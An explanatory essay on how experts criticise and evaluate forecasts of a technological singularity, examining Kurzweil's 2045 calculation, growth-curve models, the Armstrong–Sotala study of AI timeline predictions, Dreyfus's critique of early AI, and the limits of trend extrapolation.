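# How experts criticise, score and evaluate forecasts of a technological singularity

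## What a singularity forecast claims

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which machine intelligence grows so fast that it causes a break in human history. A singularity forecast predicts such an event, often by a stated year. Mathematicians described versions of the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made it widely known with a 2005 book that predicted a singularity in 2045.

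The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. The function y = 1/x has a singularity at x = 0, because y grows past any limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero itself. Physicists also use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their theory gives an infinite density and the known laws stop working. Some of the people who applied the word to history meant it as a metaphor for the runaway growth, and others as a metaphor for the failure of the known laws.

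The question is relevant in late 2026 because AI systems have begun to do research, including some AI research. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite recent results including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them in a form that software can check. They estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing power behind AI about tenfold a year. They say it is unknown at what point the automation of AI research will run into limits.

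### Three meanings of one word

The oldest of the three is about a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument shows only that improvement could continue, not that each step would be as large or as quick as the last, which an explosion also requires. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

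Many readers remember that last passage because Vinge (1993) quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He credited an earlier use of the word to John von Neumann, who in the 1950s had talked of technology "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and he was most interested in its effect on prediction.

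Vinge argues by analogy with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments even faster would be to us as we are to animals, and we could no more foresee their world than a chimpanzee could foresee ours. The singularity in this sense is a horizon, a point where "our models must be discarded". In a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge asked whether anyone now knew more about life after the singularity, and answered that no one did.

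Vinge was unusually definite about timing. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept that window in 2010. He based it largely on steady improvement in computer hardware, although he expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after machines had substantially exceeded the brain's raw power. He also described what failure would look like. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to sustain it, and nothing would ever "wake up".

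Kurzweil's definition is the broadest. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and be part of the change themselves. He also thought that Vinge's horizon was only partly opaque and that we can make meaningful statements about what lies beyond it, as he often did.

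Any one of these claims can hold without the others. Machines might redesign themselves in a rapid burst that outsiders could predict quite well. A single superhuman machine might make the future unpredictable even if it were never improved. Decades of steady growth might change life beyond recognition without any machine designing its successor. Evidence for one claim therefore supports another only with an additional argument. Kurzweil's claim is also the hardest to check, since "so rapid" and "so deep" set no threshold.

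All three forecasters pick a quantity, say that its growth will accelerate, and infer a break in history. Good uses the design skill of machines, Vinge starts from computer hardware, and Kurzweil uses several quantities. One of Kurzweil's is the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, which people can look up. Another is the "rate of progress", which he said was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. No instrument measures progress in such years, and a critic can accept the computing curve without accepting this one.

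### What "accelerating" can mean

The middle part of the form, accelerated growth, covers several curves with very different consequences, depending on how the growth rate changes with current size.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so the percentage gain shrinks as the total rises. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage gain rises with the quantity, so the doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, begins like exponential growth, but its percentage gain falls towards zero as the quantity nears a ceiling. If N is the quantity, its gain per unit of time is a constant for linear growth, rN for exponential growth, kN² for the simplest hyperbolic case, and rN(1 − N/K) for logistic growth with a ceiling K.

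In the table all four curves start at 1 and reach 2 in year 4. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | no finite value |
| 16 | 5 | 16 | 14.4 | – |
| 24 | 7 | 64 | 40.7 | – |
| 40 | 11 | 1,024 | 92.0 | – |

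The hyperbolic column doubles after four years, then two, then one, then six months, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 8. Only this curve contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, and nothing physical can follow it to the end. Genewein and colleagues write that frictions in finite systems typically lower the growth rate well before that point, producing an S-shaped curve. They trace the idea of hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist.

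The exponential and logistic columns agree to the first decimal place in year 8, but by year 40 the exponential value is eleven times the logistic one. Someone with only the first eight years of data could not tell which curve they were on. Trend extrapolation means continuing the curve anyway, without a model of what drives it.

Kurzweil has said since 2005 that growth rates stay finite, so his singularity is not hyperbolic. He says it would look like a break only to people without enhanced minds. He does claim that information technology grows faster than exponentially. As computers become more useful, people spend more on improving them, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. He calls this "double" exponential growth, and it too gives a finite number for every date.

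Kurzweil's image of a "knee of the curve" is misleading because an exponential curve has no knee. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee, where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon explosive. An exponential curve doubles in the same time everywhere, and the apparent bend moves when the graph's vertical scale changes. Any date can therefore look like the knee on a suitably chosen scale.

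### Kurzweil's chain

Kurzweil's forecast has had more readers and critics than the others, and it has the most explicit steps. In simplified form, it has five linked steps.

1. Computing power per dollar grows exponentially. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time for information technologies at about a year. He explains the growth by what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, his claim that technological progress feeds on itself. To support this link one needs price records, and also a reason to think that the record will continue.

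2. Hardware reaches the brain's level at a date one can calculate. Kurzweil expected this of supercomputers by about 2010 and of personal computers by about 2020. Price records are no help here without an estimate of how much computing a brain does.

3. Software of matching ability follows. Brain scanning would let researchers work out the brain's principles of operation and copy them, which would give effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that its written conversation could pass for a person's. The evidence for this has to come from neuroscience or from AI research.

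4. Machines then improve themselves. Once they can design technology as well as people do, and have access to their own source code, each round of improvement comes sooner than the last. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, that is, on how much a technology improves for each increase in research effort.

5. Society is transformed. Tiny robots in the bloodstream reverse ageing and extend the mind, and most of civilisation's intelligence becomes nonbiological. This is a claim about medicine, manufacturing, economics and law, and about how quickly people adopt what engineers can build.

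Success at one link is weak evidence of success at the next. Chips could keep getting cheaper for decades without anyone finding the necessary software. Machines could match human researchers, but each further gain could then take twice the effort of the one before. Even if machines became far better than people at research, clinical trials and planning permission could still limit how fast hospitals and building sites change. Someone who gave each of the five links an 80 percent probability, assuming all the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about 33 percent.

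Hidden assumptions, which a forecaster relies on without stating, are mostly found between the links. Kurzweil saw the gap between the second link and the third. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' step-by-step reconstruction of his argument, quotes him as saying that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He argued that knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially. But AI Impacts points out that he never measured that growth in years or compared it with the growth of hardware, so his argument cannot show that the software will arrive on time. When he reviewed AI's progress in 2024, he credited new algorithms and large amounts of data, and his main examples were language models, so the third link may turn out to be right about the date but wrong about the method.

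### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity comes from a calculation that AI Impacts has set out with page references. He estimated that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. A year's new hardware would then perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. He did not call this the singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new hardware would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

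Why a billion? AI Impacts could find no reason why the crossing in the early 2030s should leave the world recognisable and the later one should not. The choice matters. At the growth rate in the calculation, a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by about five years. (AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares a yearly flow of new machines with a standing stock of brains. This is a smaller problem, since computers last only a few years.)

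The mid-2040s date also depends on the "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises. Price-performance must go from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, which takes thirty doublings in twelve to fifteen years. That is one every five or six months, about twice as fast as the rate Kurzweil reported in 2005. Yet his *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives a current doubling time of about sixteen months. At that pace, fifteen years would bring eleven doublings, an increase by a factor of roughly 2,400 rather than the required billion.

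This does not refute the 2045 forecast. Spending on AI hardware has grown much faster than chips have improved, and algorithms have also become more efficient. If the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate continued, it would amount to a billionfold increase in nine years. But basing the forecast on that growth would be a different argument, with different premises to defend.

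Kurzweil has not changed his dates for the Turing test or the singularity. He first predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The 2024 book repeats this prediction, places the singularity "around 2045" and says progress is on schedule. In a radio interview that June, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that he was sticking with 2045 and that a machine would probably pass the test before 2029. Asked why he had been right when others were not, he pointed to his graph of computing power per dollar, which he said he had used for most of his predictions.

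The meaning of the dates has been less stable. In the interview, Kurzweil attached 2029 both to the Turing test and to AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he described as a computer that can do basically anything a human can do. A machine could pass the Turing test, which is a test of conversation, and still fall well short of AGI. The 2005 calculation ties 2045 to a quantity of hardware, while the 2024 book ties it to people whose minds, joined to computers in the cloud, have grown millions of times more powerful. In a 2026 newsletter post, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, an author who calls Kurzweil his mentor describes 2045 as the year when AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and begins to improve itself. By Kurzweil's 2005 figures, a single year's new hardware matches all human brains more than a decade before 2045.

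## Why critics question the premises rather than the date

Expert critics of singularity forecasts spend most of their effort on the premises and fairly little on the date, because the premises are easier to check. The only conclusive way to test a forecast of a singularity in 2045 is to wait, and by then the answer will be too late for anyone who had to plan around it. But anyone can already look up what a given amount of computing cost last year, or ask how Kurzweil arrived at his estimate of the brain's computing power.

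The long wait also gives forecasters little chance to improve their judgment, because people learn to judge well from quick, frequent feedback. Someone who predicted in 2005 that a singularity would come in 2045 will find out at most once, after forty years, whether the prediction was right. Until then, only the argument supports the date, and a coherent argument is weaker support than it seems. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens.

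### When an expert's judgement is worth having

Psychologists who studied decision-making used to report that experts make flawed judgements, while cognitive scientists found them better than novices in nearly every way. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out that the two groups had studied different professions. The decision researchers had looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, where the expert judges behaviour, and the cognitive scientists at fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable. He concluded that competence depends partly on the task. Knowledge, temperament, cognitive skill and sound decision strategies all matter, but experts who have them can still fail if the task is unsuitable.

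In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) applied Shanteau's list of task features to AI forecasts. "Stimuli" in the list means whatever the expert has to judge.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| the stimuli are static | the stimuli change |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| experts agree on the stimuli | experts disagree on the stimuli |
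| the problems are more predictable | the problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is available | only subjective analysis is available |
| the problem splits into parts | the problem does not split into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

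Weather forecasters have many of the advantages in the left column. Someone who predicts the next day's temperature gets feedback 365 times a year. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), a study of temperature and rain forecasts, found that the forecasters were highly accurate and mostly agreed with one another. It also found that the quantity being forecast made much more difference than who was forecasting it.

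Predicting a date for human-level AI has almost none of the features that help experts make good judgements. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found only one that clearly favours the forecasters, which is that people expect them to make errors. Human-level AI does not exist yet, and most experts who give a date for it never receive feedback on their prediction.

A forecaster can make a problem better suited to expert judgment by splitting it into parts or making interim predictions. Experts often do better still when they write their criteria down as a simple model and use it to make the predictions, according to research that Armstrong and colleagues cite. Critics split the problem when they divide a singularity forecast into premises. Engineers can measure the price of computing every year and agree on the result, whereas the singularity would happen only once. Some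 premises remain poorly suited to expert judgment, including any claim about how society will respond.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

If the theory is correct, published dates for human-level AI should be poor. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala tested this on a collection of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012. Two researchers had assembled it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of the predictions, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to decide whether the forecaster meant a range or a deadline.

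The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even after excluding those beyond 2100. Over a third of the predictions put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, which is near enough to make the work seem relevant and far enough away that a failure would not embarrass the forecaster in mid-career. The fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

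One prominent finding of the study, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', was a mistake. The 2014 paper repeated it, giving a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster reached the prediction. Their 62 "experts" were the 62 entries labelled "expert authority", roughly those that relied on expert opinion without further reasons. Five people, including Kurzweil and Good, appear in both groups.

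The predicted dates do differ by the forecasters' field. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions, with duplicates and survey summaries removed. Among those from 2000 onwards, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers, about 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. These groups are tiny, with only six people in each of the last two. The dates alone cannot show whether AGI researchers expect AI sooner because they know more or because the people most optimistic about a field are the ones who enter it, as AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests may happen.

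Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the overall verdict on the experts still holds, because they disagree widely and many of their predictions have already failed. He is right, since with a spread of 26 years, many of these forecasters will have missed by decades whichever year turns out to be correct. However, the sample of 95 is small compared with the roughly 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI that existed by 2018, according to one count that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites. People who volunteer a date in public also tend to name one about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. A wide spread doesn't show that any particular forecast is wrong, since one careful person among the 95 may have got it right. But it does make an expert's name poor evidence for a date, so a reader has to look at the argument.

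### Taking the argument apart

Armstrong and colleagues first ask what a forecast rules out. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 needs little interpretation, because a reader can tell what would count as failure. Readers have to study the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 more carefully to establish what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not.

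Impossibility arguments also need to be restated as testable claims, and they often become weaker as a result. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that is true but that the system cannot prove. This places no limit on a machine's observable behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues extract a much weaker testable claim, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. Another argument against AI starts from a theorem that no algorithm can outperform all others in every circumstance. The theorem still allows a machine to outperform every human being in every situation that a human being will ever meet. Armstrong and colleagues ask critics to look for the most reasonable testable version of a claim, rather than the one that is easiest to refute. They leave the testing itself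 for later.

Critics then look for hidden assumptions, including ones the forecaster was unaware of. Their best example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. One of them had designed the IBM 701, a leading computer with 73,728 bits of memory. Expecting such machines to become intelligent meant assuming that most of the processing in a human brain is wasted. In 1955 this assumption was not obviously right or wrong, but people could have debated it directly.

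Exposing an assumption limits a forecast to futures in which the assumption holds, which makes the forecast more likely to be true but less informative. For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, explicitly makes its main estimates conditional on science continuing undisrupted. Armstrong and Sotala warn that exposing assumptions can end in a hundred pages of special cases. They advise stopping once both sides agree that they have found what they really disagree about.

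Another distinction is between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that will succeed if people put in enough effort and money. Managers can often estimate how long it will take, at least for projects they are not running themselves. Insight requires a new idea. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, although they know exactly what they want to prove. With AI, it may not even be clear which ideas are missing.

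Many singularity forecasts extrapolate the growth of computing power to the year when it matches the brain, then put human-level AI in that year or soon after. Even if the extrapolation is excellent, the last step relies on the forecaster's judgement that hard work will be enough and no new idea will be needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no argument for this step. They made an exception for plans to scan a human brain and simulate it in detail, because there is a reasonable case that enough hard work would make them succeed. Kurzweil does argue for the step by appealing to brain scanning, but his argument rests on neuroscience, so chip prices cannot confirm it.

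### Replaying history

Some forecasts extend a trend without giving a mechanism that critics can examine, so critics can only say whether the extrapolation looks plausible. Armstrong proposed a "counterfactual resiliency check" to address this problem in a 2012 post, *Non-causal models*.

A critic can test a model that predicts an outcome from past trends by imagining a different history, consistent with what scientists and historians know, in which the trends change but the real outcome stays the same. The critic can also keep the trends and change the outcome. If either is easy to do, the trends do not determine the outcome as the model requires. Armstrong's toy example is a theory that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. An asteroid strike in the English Channel would have left the theses unchanged but made the prediction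 false. The theorist would object that asteroids were obviously excluded, which is useful because it makes a hidden assumption explicit.

Moore's law does well on this check. It began as Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Armstrong imagined that Intel had gone bankrupt early, or that nobody had discovered a key manufacturing technique or thought of some major use for computers. He did not think any of these would clearly have broken the trend, which had already survived several changes of technology. The trend did seem to depend on a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe.

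The Law of Accelerating Returns holds up badly when critics consider how history could have gone differently, because Kurzweil applies it to the evolution of life and the whole history of technology as well as to computers. More meteor impacts could have delayed complex life by many millions of years, and a second, deadlier Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Anyone who thinks progress would have kept the same pace regardless must reject much of what geologists, biologists and historians believe. Armstrong and colleagues add that Kurzweil is not an expert in those fields and that they could find no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law, which they call "a literary device". When they restrict it to computing in recent decades, they find it about as resilient as Moore's law, so rejecting the broader version does not undermine the price curve that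 Kurzweil's dates depend on.

The check is less objective than it looks. One reader of the post objected that people in at least seven parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of one another, after living far longer as hunters. Perhaps large transitions depend less on luck than Armstrong supposed. Another reader credited the end of the last ice age, which would make the timing an accident of climate. Armstrong also admits that nobody really knows what causes Moore's law and that some trivial change might have derailed it. This is a serious weakness, because a critic who doesn't know what causes a trend can't tell what to vary, so the trend passes the check by default. Imagining alternative pasts also reveals little about future limits. Chips could have followed the same curve in every alternative twentieth century and still hit the same physical barrier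 in the twenty-first.

### Hubert Dreyfus against the AI laboratories

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the premises of AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), when the field was barely ten years old. He wrote it after the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were leading an AI programme, hired him as a consultant through his brother Stuart, who worked there (Brey, 2001).

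Dreyfus began with predictions that were about to fall due. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus compared this with the record. The chess program that Newell and Simon had written with a colleague lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A geometry program was admired for a "new" proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, but historians had already attributed the same proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. American agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with little to show for it. In each area Dreyfus saw early success, then large claims, then unexpected difficulty.

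So far Dreyfus had only a trend of his own, and he then looked for a cause. AI researchers believed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so a program that could do simple things could grow into one that could do hard things. Dreyfus replied that people also rely on abilities the programs lacked altogether. He argued that people stay vaguely aware of things they are not attending to, separate the essential from the accidental, and cope with ambiguity without first resolving it.

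In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* he set out four assumptions behind the field's optimism:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works in discrete steps, with neurons acting as on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind handles pieces of information according to formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption is that people can express all knowledge in such rules.
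- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense without the others.

Together, the four assumptions imply that enough routine work will produce AI. If knowledge is a set of rules and the world is a set of facts, enough programmers can eventually type everything in. If those last two assumptions are false, hiring more programmers does not help. (You On AI Encyclopedia's *Alchemy and AI* places all four assumptions in the 1965 paper, but the paper's contents page lists only an "associationist assumption".)

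The AI researchers Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's 1965 report. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which addressed the charge that Simon had hidden the field's difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions astoundingly prescient for 1965 and think he was often right for the right reasons. The optimism about AI faded, decent chess programs were still a long way off, and ambiguity and context proved as troublesome as he had argued.

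Dreyfus went wrong when he generalised from the programs of his day to all digital computers. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing model. A digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) told his students that neural networks outperformed people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had found stagnation: games, translation and pattern recognition. The exception was problem solving, but the mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues cite make it hard to argue that it still is one.

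Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections, so nobody has to write rules for recognising a face. In a later essay, the Dreyfus brothers describe two rival schools, one that manipulated symbols by logic and one that simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Hubert Dreyfus's objections to the first school hold up well, but the second succeeded on ordinary digital hardware, which his 1965 conclusion had ruled out.

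Armstrong and colleagues doubt that a sensible reader in 1965 could have known whether to believe the Dartmouth organisers or Dreyfus. The organisers had built computers and knew from experience what the machines could do, and their plan was modest in tone and well divided into parts. Dreyfus had no background in AI and compared its practitioners to alchemists. The organisers should have been more reliable by almost every criterion in the 2014 paper, but they were badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that their own tools provide only weak evidence.

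### Finding the right expert for each link

No profession studies the singularity as a whole, so no group of experts is an obvious choice to settle disputes about it. Such a group often does exist for a single premise, and different people can test each of the five steps in Kurzweil's argument.

Chip engineers can compare the price curve with new measurements and say what would have to change in the next generation of chips to continue the trend. Measurements already show computing per dollar improving far more slowly than Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 will eventually require.

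Neuroscientists can test the estimate of how much computing a brain does. If the true figure were a thousand times higher than Kurzweil's, hardware would need ten more doublings to reach it, which would take about thirteen years at the current doubling time of sixteen months. An error that large would postpone the date without undoing the forecast. A failure to discover how the brain works could do more damage, because the forecast also depends on progress in software. The software entrepreneur Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this argument against Kurzweil in 2011.

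AI researchers can test the software link by building systems. They can measure how much of a system's improvement comes from more computing alone and how much from new ideas, and how much of their own research an AI system completes without help. Economists can measure the returns to research, such as how many more scientists an industry needs each year to keep improving at the same rate. They can also study how long firms and hospitals take to adopt a machine that already works.

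Each of these experts is an outsider on the next step of the argument. A neuroscientist has no special knowledge of how fast hospitals buy equipment, and a chip engineer may know very little about memory in the brain. Kurzweil has worked on speech and text recognition, so Armstrong and colleagues count him as an expert on AI and a layman on evolution. To keep a famous name from influencing the assessment, they suggest imagining that the same argument came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checking whether it seems any better or worse. This works equally well for arguments from famous sceptics. When qualified people still disagree, a record of clear predictions that came true helps somewhat, which is why volunteers scored Kurzweil's predictions for the 2014 paper.

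### What a refuted premise leaves standing

If critics show that a premise is false, the forecaster's argument for the singularity fails, but the singularity may still happen. Concluding that it will not happen is the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which infers "not S" from "if A, then S" and "not A".

Probabilities show how much a refutation is worth. Let S be a singularity by 2045 and A the premise under attack. Then

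P(S) = P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × P(not A),

where P(S | A) is the probability of S if A is true. Take a reader who gives A an 80 percent chance, and who thinks S has a 50 percent chance if A is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. For this reader P(S) is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 42 percent. If a critic proves A false, P(S) falls to 10 percent. If the critic shows only that the forecaster had no good evidence for A, and the reader's confidence in A drops to 50 percent, P(S) falls to 30 percent.

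The 10 percent, the probability of reaching the same result by any other route, matters most here. A second reader who puts it at 40 percent starts at 48 percent and ends at 40, so the same refutation hardly changes his forecast. Critics and forecasters seldom estimate this number. The 33 percent that comes from five links at 80 percent each covers only Kurzweil's route, so the overall probability of a singularity could be higher.

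In 2005, a critic of Kurzweil's claim about software could have reasonably argued that neuroscientists would not understand the brain well enough to copy it by the mid-2020s. But language models came from a different approach, so the critic could have been right about neuroscience and still wrong about the software.

A critic who says there will be no singularity by 2045 is making a forecast, which goes further than refuting a premise. The forecast has to rule out every route to a singularity, including those nobody has thought of yet, and the critic will wait as long as Kurzweil to learn whether it was right.

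## Extending a past trend into the future

Kurzweil's argument begins with a chart of calculations per second per dollar. Equal steps up the vertical axis multiply the value by equal factors, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, which can be extended to predict when the value will reach a target. If the present value is N, the target is T and the doubling time is D, the predicted wait is D × log₂(T/N). For example, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or about twenty years if each doubling takes two years.

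An error in the doubling time, D, usually shifts the forecast date much more than an error in the target. Setting the target too low by a factor of two makes the date too early by one doubling time, perhaps a year or two, whereas getting D wrong by a factor of two doubles or halves the entire predicted wait. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on D staying the same, and the chart shows only its past values.

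### The Law of Accelerating Returns

Kurzweil expects the doubling time to stay short because engineers use the products of one stage to build the next, as when they design new chips on existing computers, and because profitable technologies attract more money and people. His main evidence, in a 2001 essay and again in the 2005 book, is that the price trend is older than the microchip. He traced it from electromechanical calculators in about 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, the only one of these technologies that Moore's law covers.

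Kurzweil also uses that history to answer the objection that no exponential lasts. He agrees that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually flattens. As it does, he argues, engineers have more reason to look for a replacement, which begins its own S-curve, and the successive S-curves add up to an exponential. Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the methods of well-known futurists, finds that Kurzweil's 1990 and 2005 books both claim that some new technology will inevitably arrive and keep the growth going.

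Kurzweil's S-curves add up to an exponential only if new technologies keep arriving at the same intervals and with gains of the same size. Suppose that each new technology raises the performance ceiling a hundredfold and that a successor takes over every fifteen years. Performance then doubles about every 27 months in the long run. If the successors raise the ceiling only tenfold, the doubling time increases to four and a half years, even though every technology still gets a successor. A century of price records covers many machines but only four changes from one kind of hardware to the next, which is a small number on which to base a law.

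In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, Oxford researchers who study the costs of technologies, cite long-run studies that found computing improved faster than exponentially. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less. This independently supports part of Kurzweil's claim, that progress in computing sped up during the twentieth century. But if the rate has changed before, a forecaster needs a reason to think it will not change again, in either direction.

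The philosopher Alfred Nordmann offers a different explanation of why the chip trend lasted so long. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he argues that Moore's law succeeded partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to meet it. On this account, chipmakers kept the trend going by putting in ever more research effort, which makes it more dependable than a coincidence for as long as the industry can pay. But this gives no reason to expect the same curve in fields without such a road map. Nordmann complains that believers in the singularity apply the curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the cognitive sciences anyway.

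Kurzweil also answered the worry about natural limits, writing in 1990 that chips use very little sand and insignificant amounts of electricity, and that software uses almost no resources. Luu replies that power and resources still matter in computing. He adds that this was a lesser problem, since many of the trends Kurzweil expected to continue stopped long before resources ran short.

### Modis and the S-curve

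In 2002 Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, compiled thirteen lists of major turning points between the big bang and the present. Kurzweil used this data in his 2005 book, where he plotted the shrinking gaps between turning points as evidence of acceleration. Modis had fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the turning points and preferred the logistic, on which the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. He later argued more generally that exponential growth in nature is the early part of a logistic curve. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites Modis for the warning that people who project accelerating growth forward tend to neglect the chance that it will flatten out.

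Real measurements are too noisy to show whether growth is exponential or in the early part of a logistic curve. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so growth is 1 percent slower than on the exponential at 1 percent of the ceiling, and 10 percent slower at 10 percent. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the natural logarithm of the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24 from one year to the next. Fifteen years of such data give the average with a standard error of about 0.06, or 12 percent of its value. A technology could therefore be at a tenth of its ceiling without an analyst being able to detect that its growth had slowed.

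There would also be little time to find out. A quantity growing at that pace goes from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it in just over four years, and by then its growth rate has halved.

The same arithmetic also weakens Modis's argument. If we cannot tell from early data whether there is a ceiling, we cannot tell where it is, so anyone who draws the S-curve has to get the ceiling from another source. Modis took it from the fit. He concluded that we are roughly halfway through the lifetime of the universe, but his list of historical turning points is weak evidence for that. An engineer can look for the ceiling on chips in the size of atoms or the heat that a circuit gives off, but nobody has a comparable measurement for "change" in general. Modis's objection does establish that a good exponential fit is no evidence against a coming slowdown, though he has not shown that the slowdown has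 begun.

According to Thorstad, someone who predicts a singularity has to argue both that intelligence is growing fast and that it will keep doing so over many orders of magnitude. Current growth rates support only the first claim.

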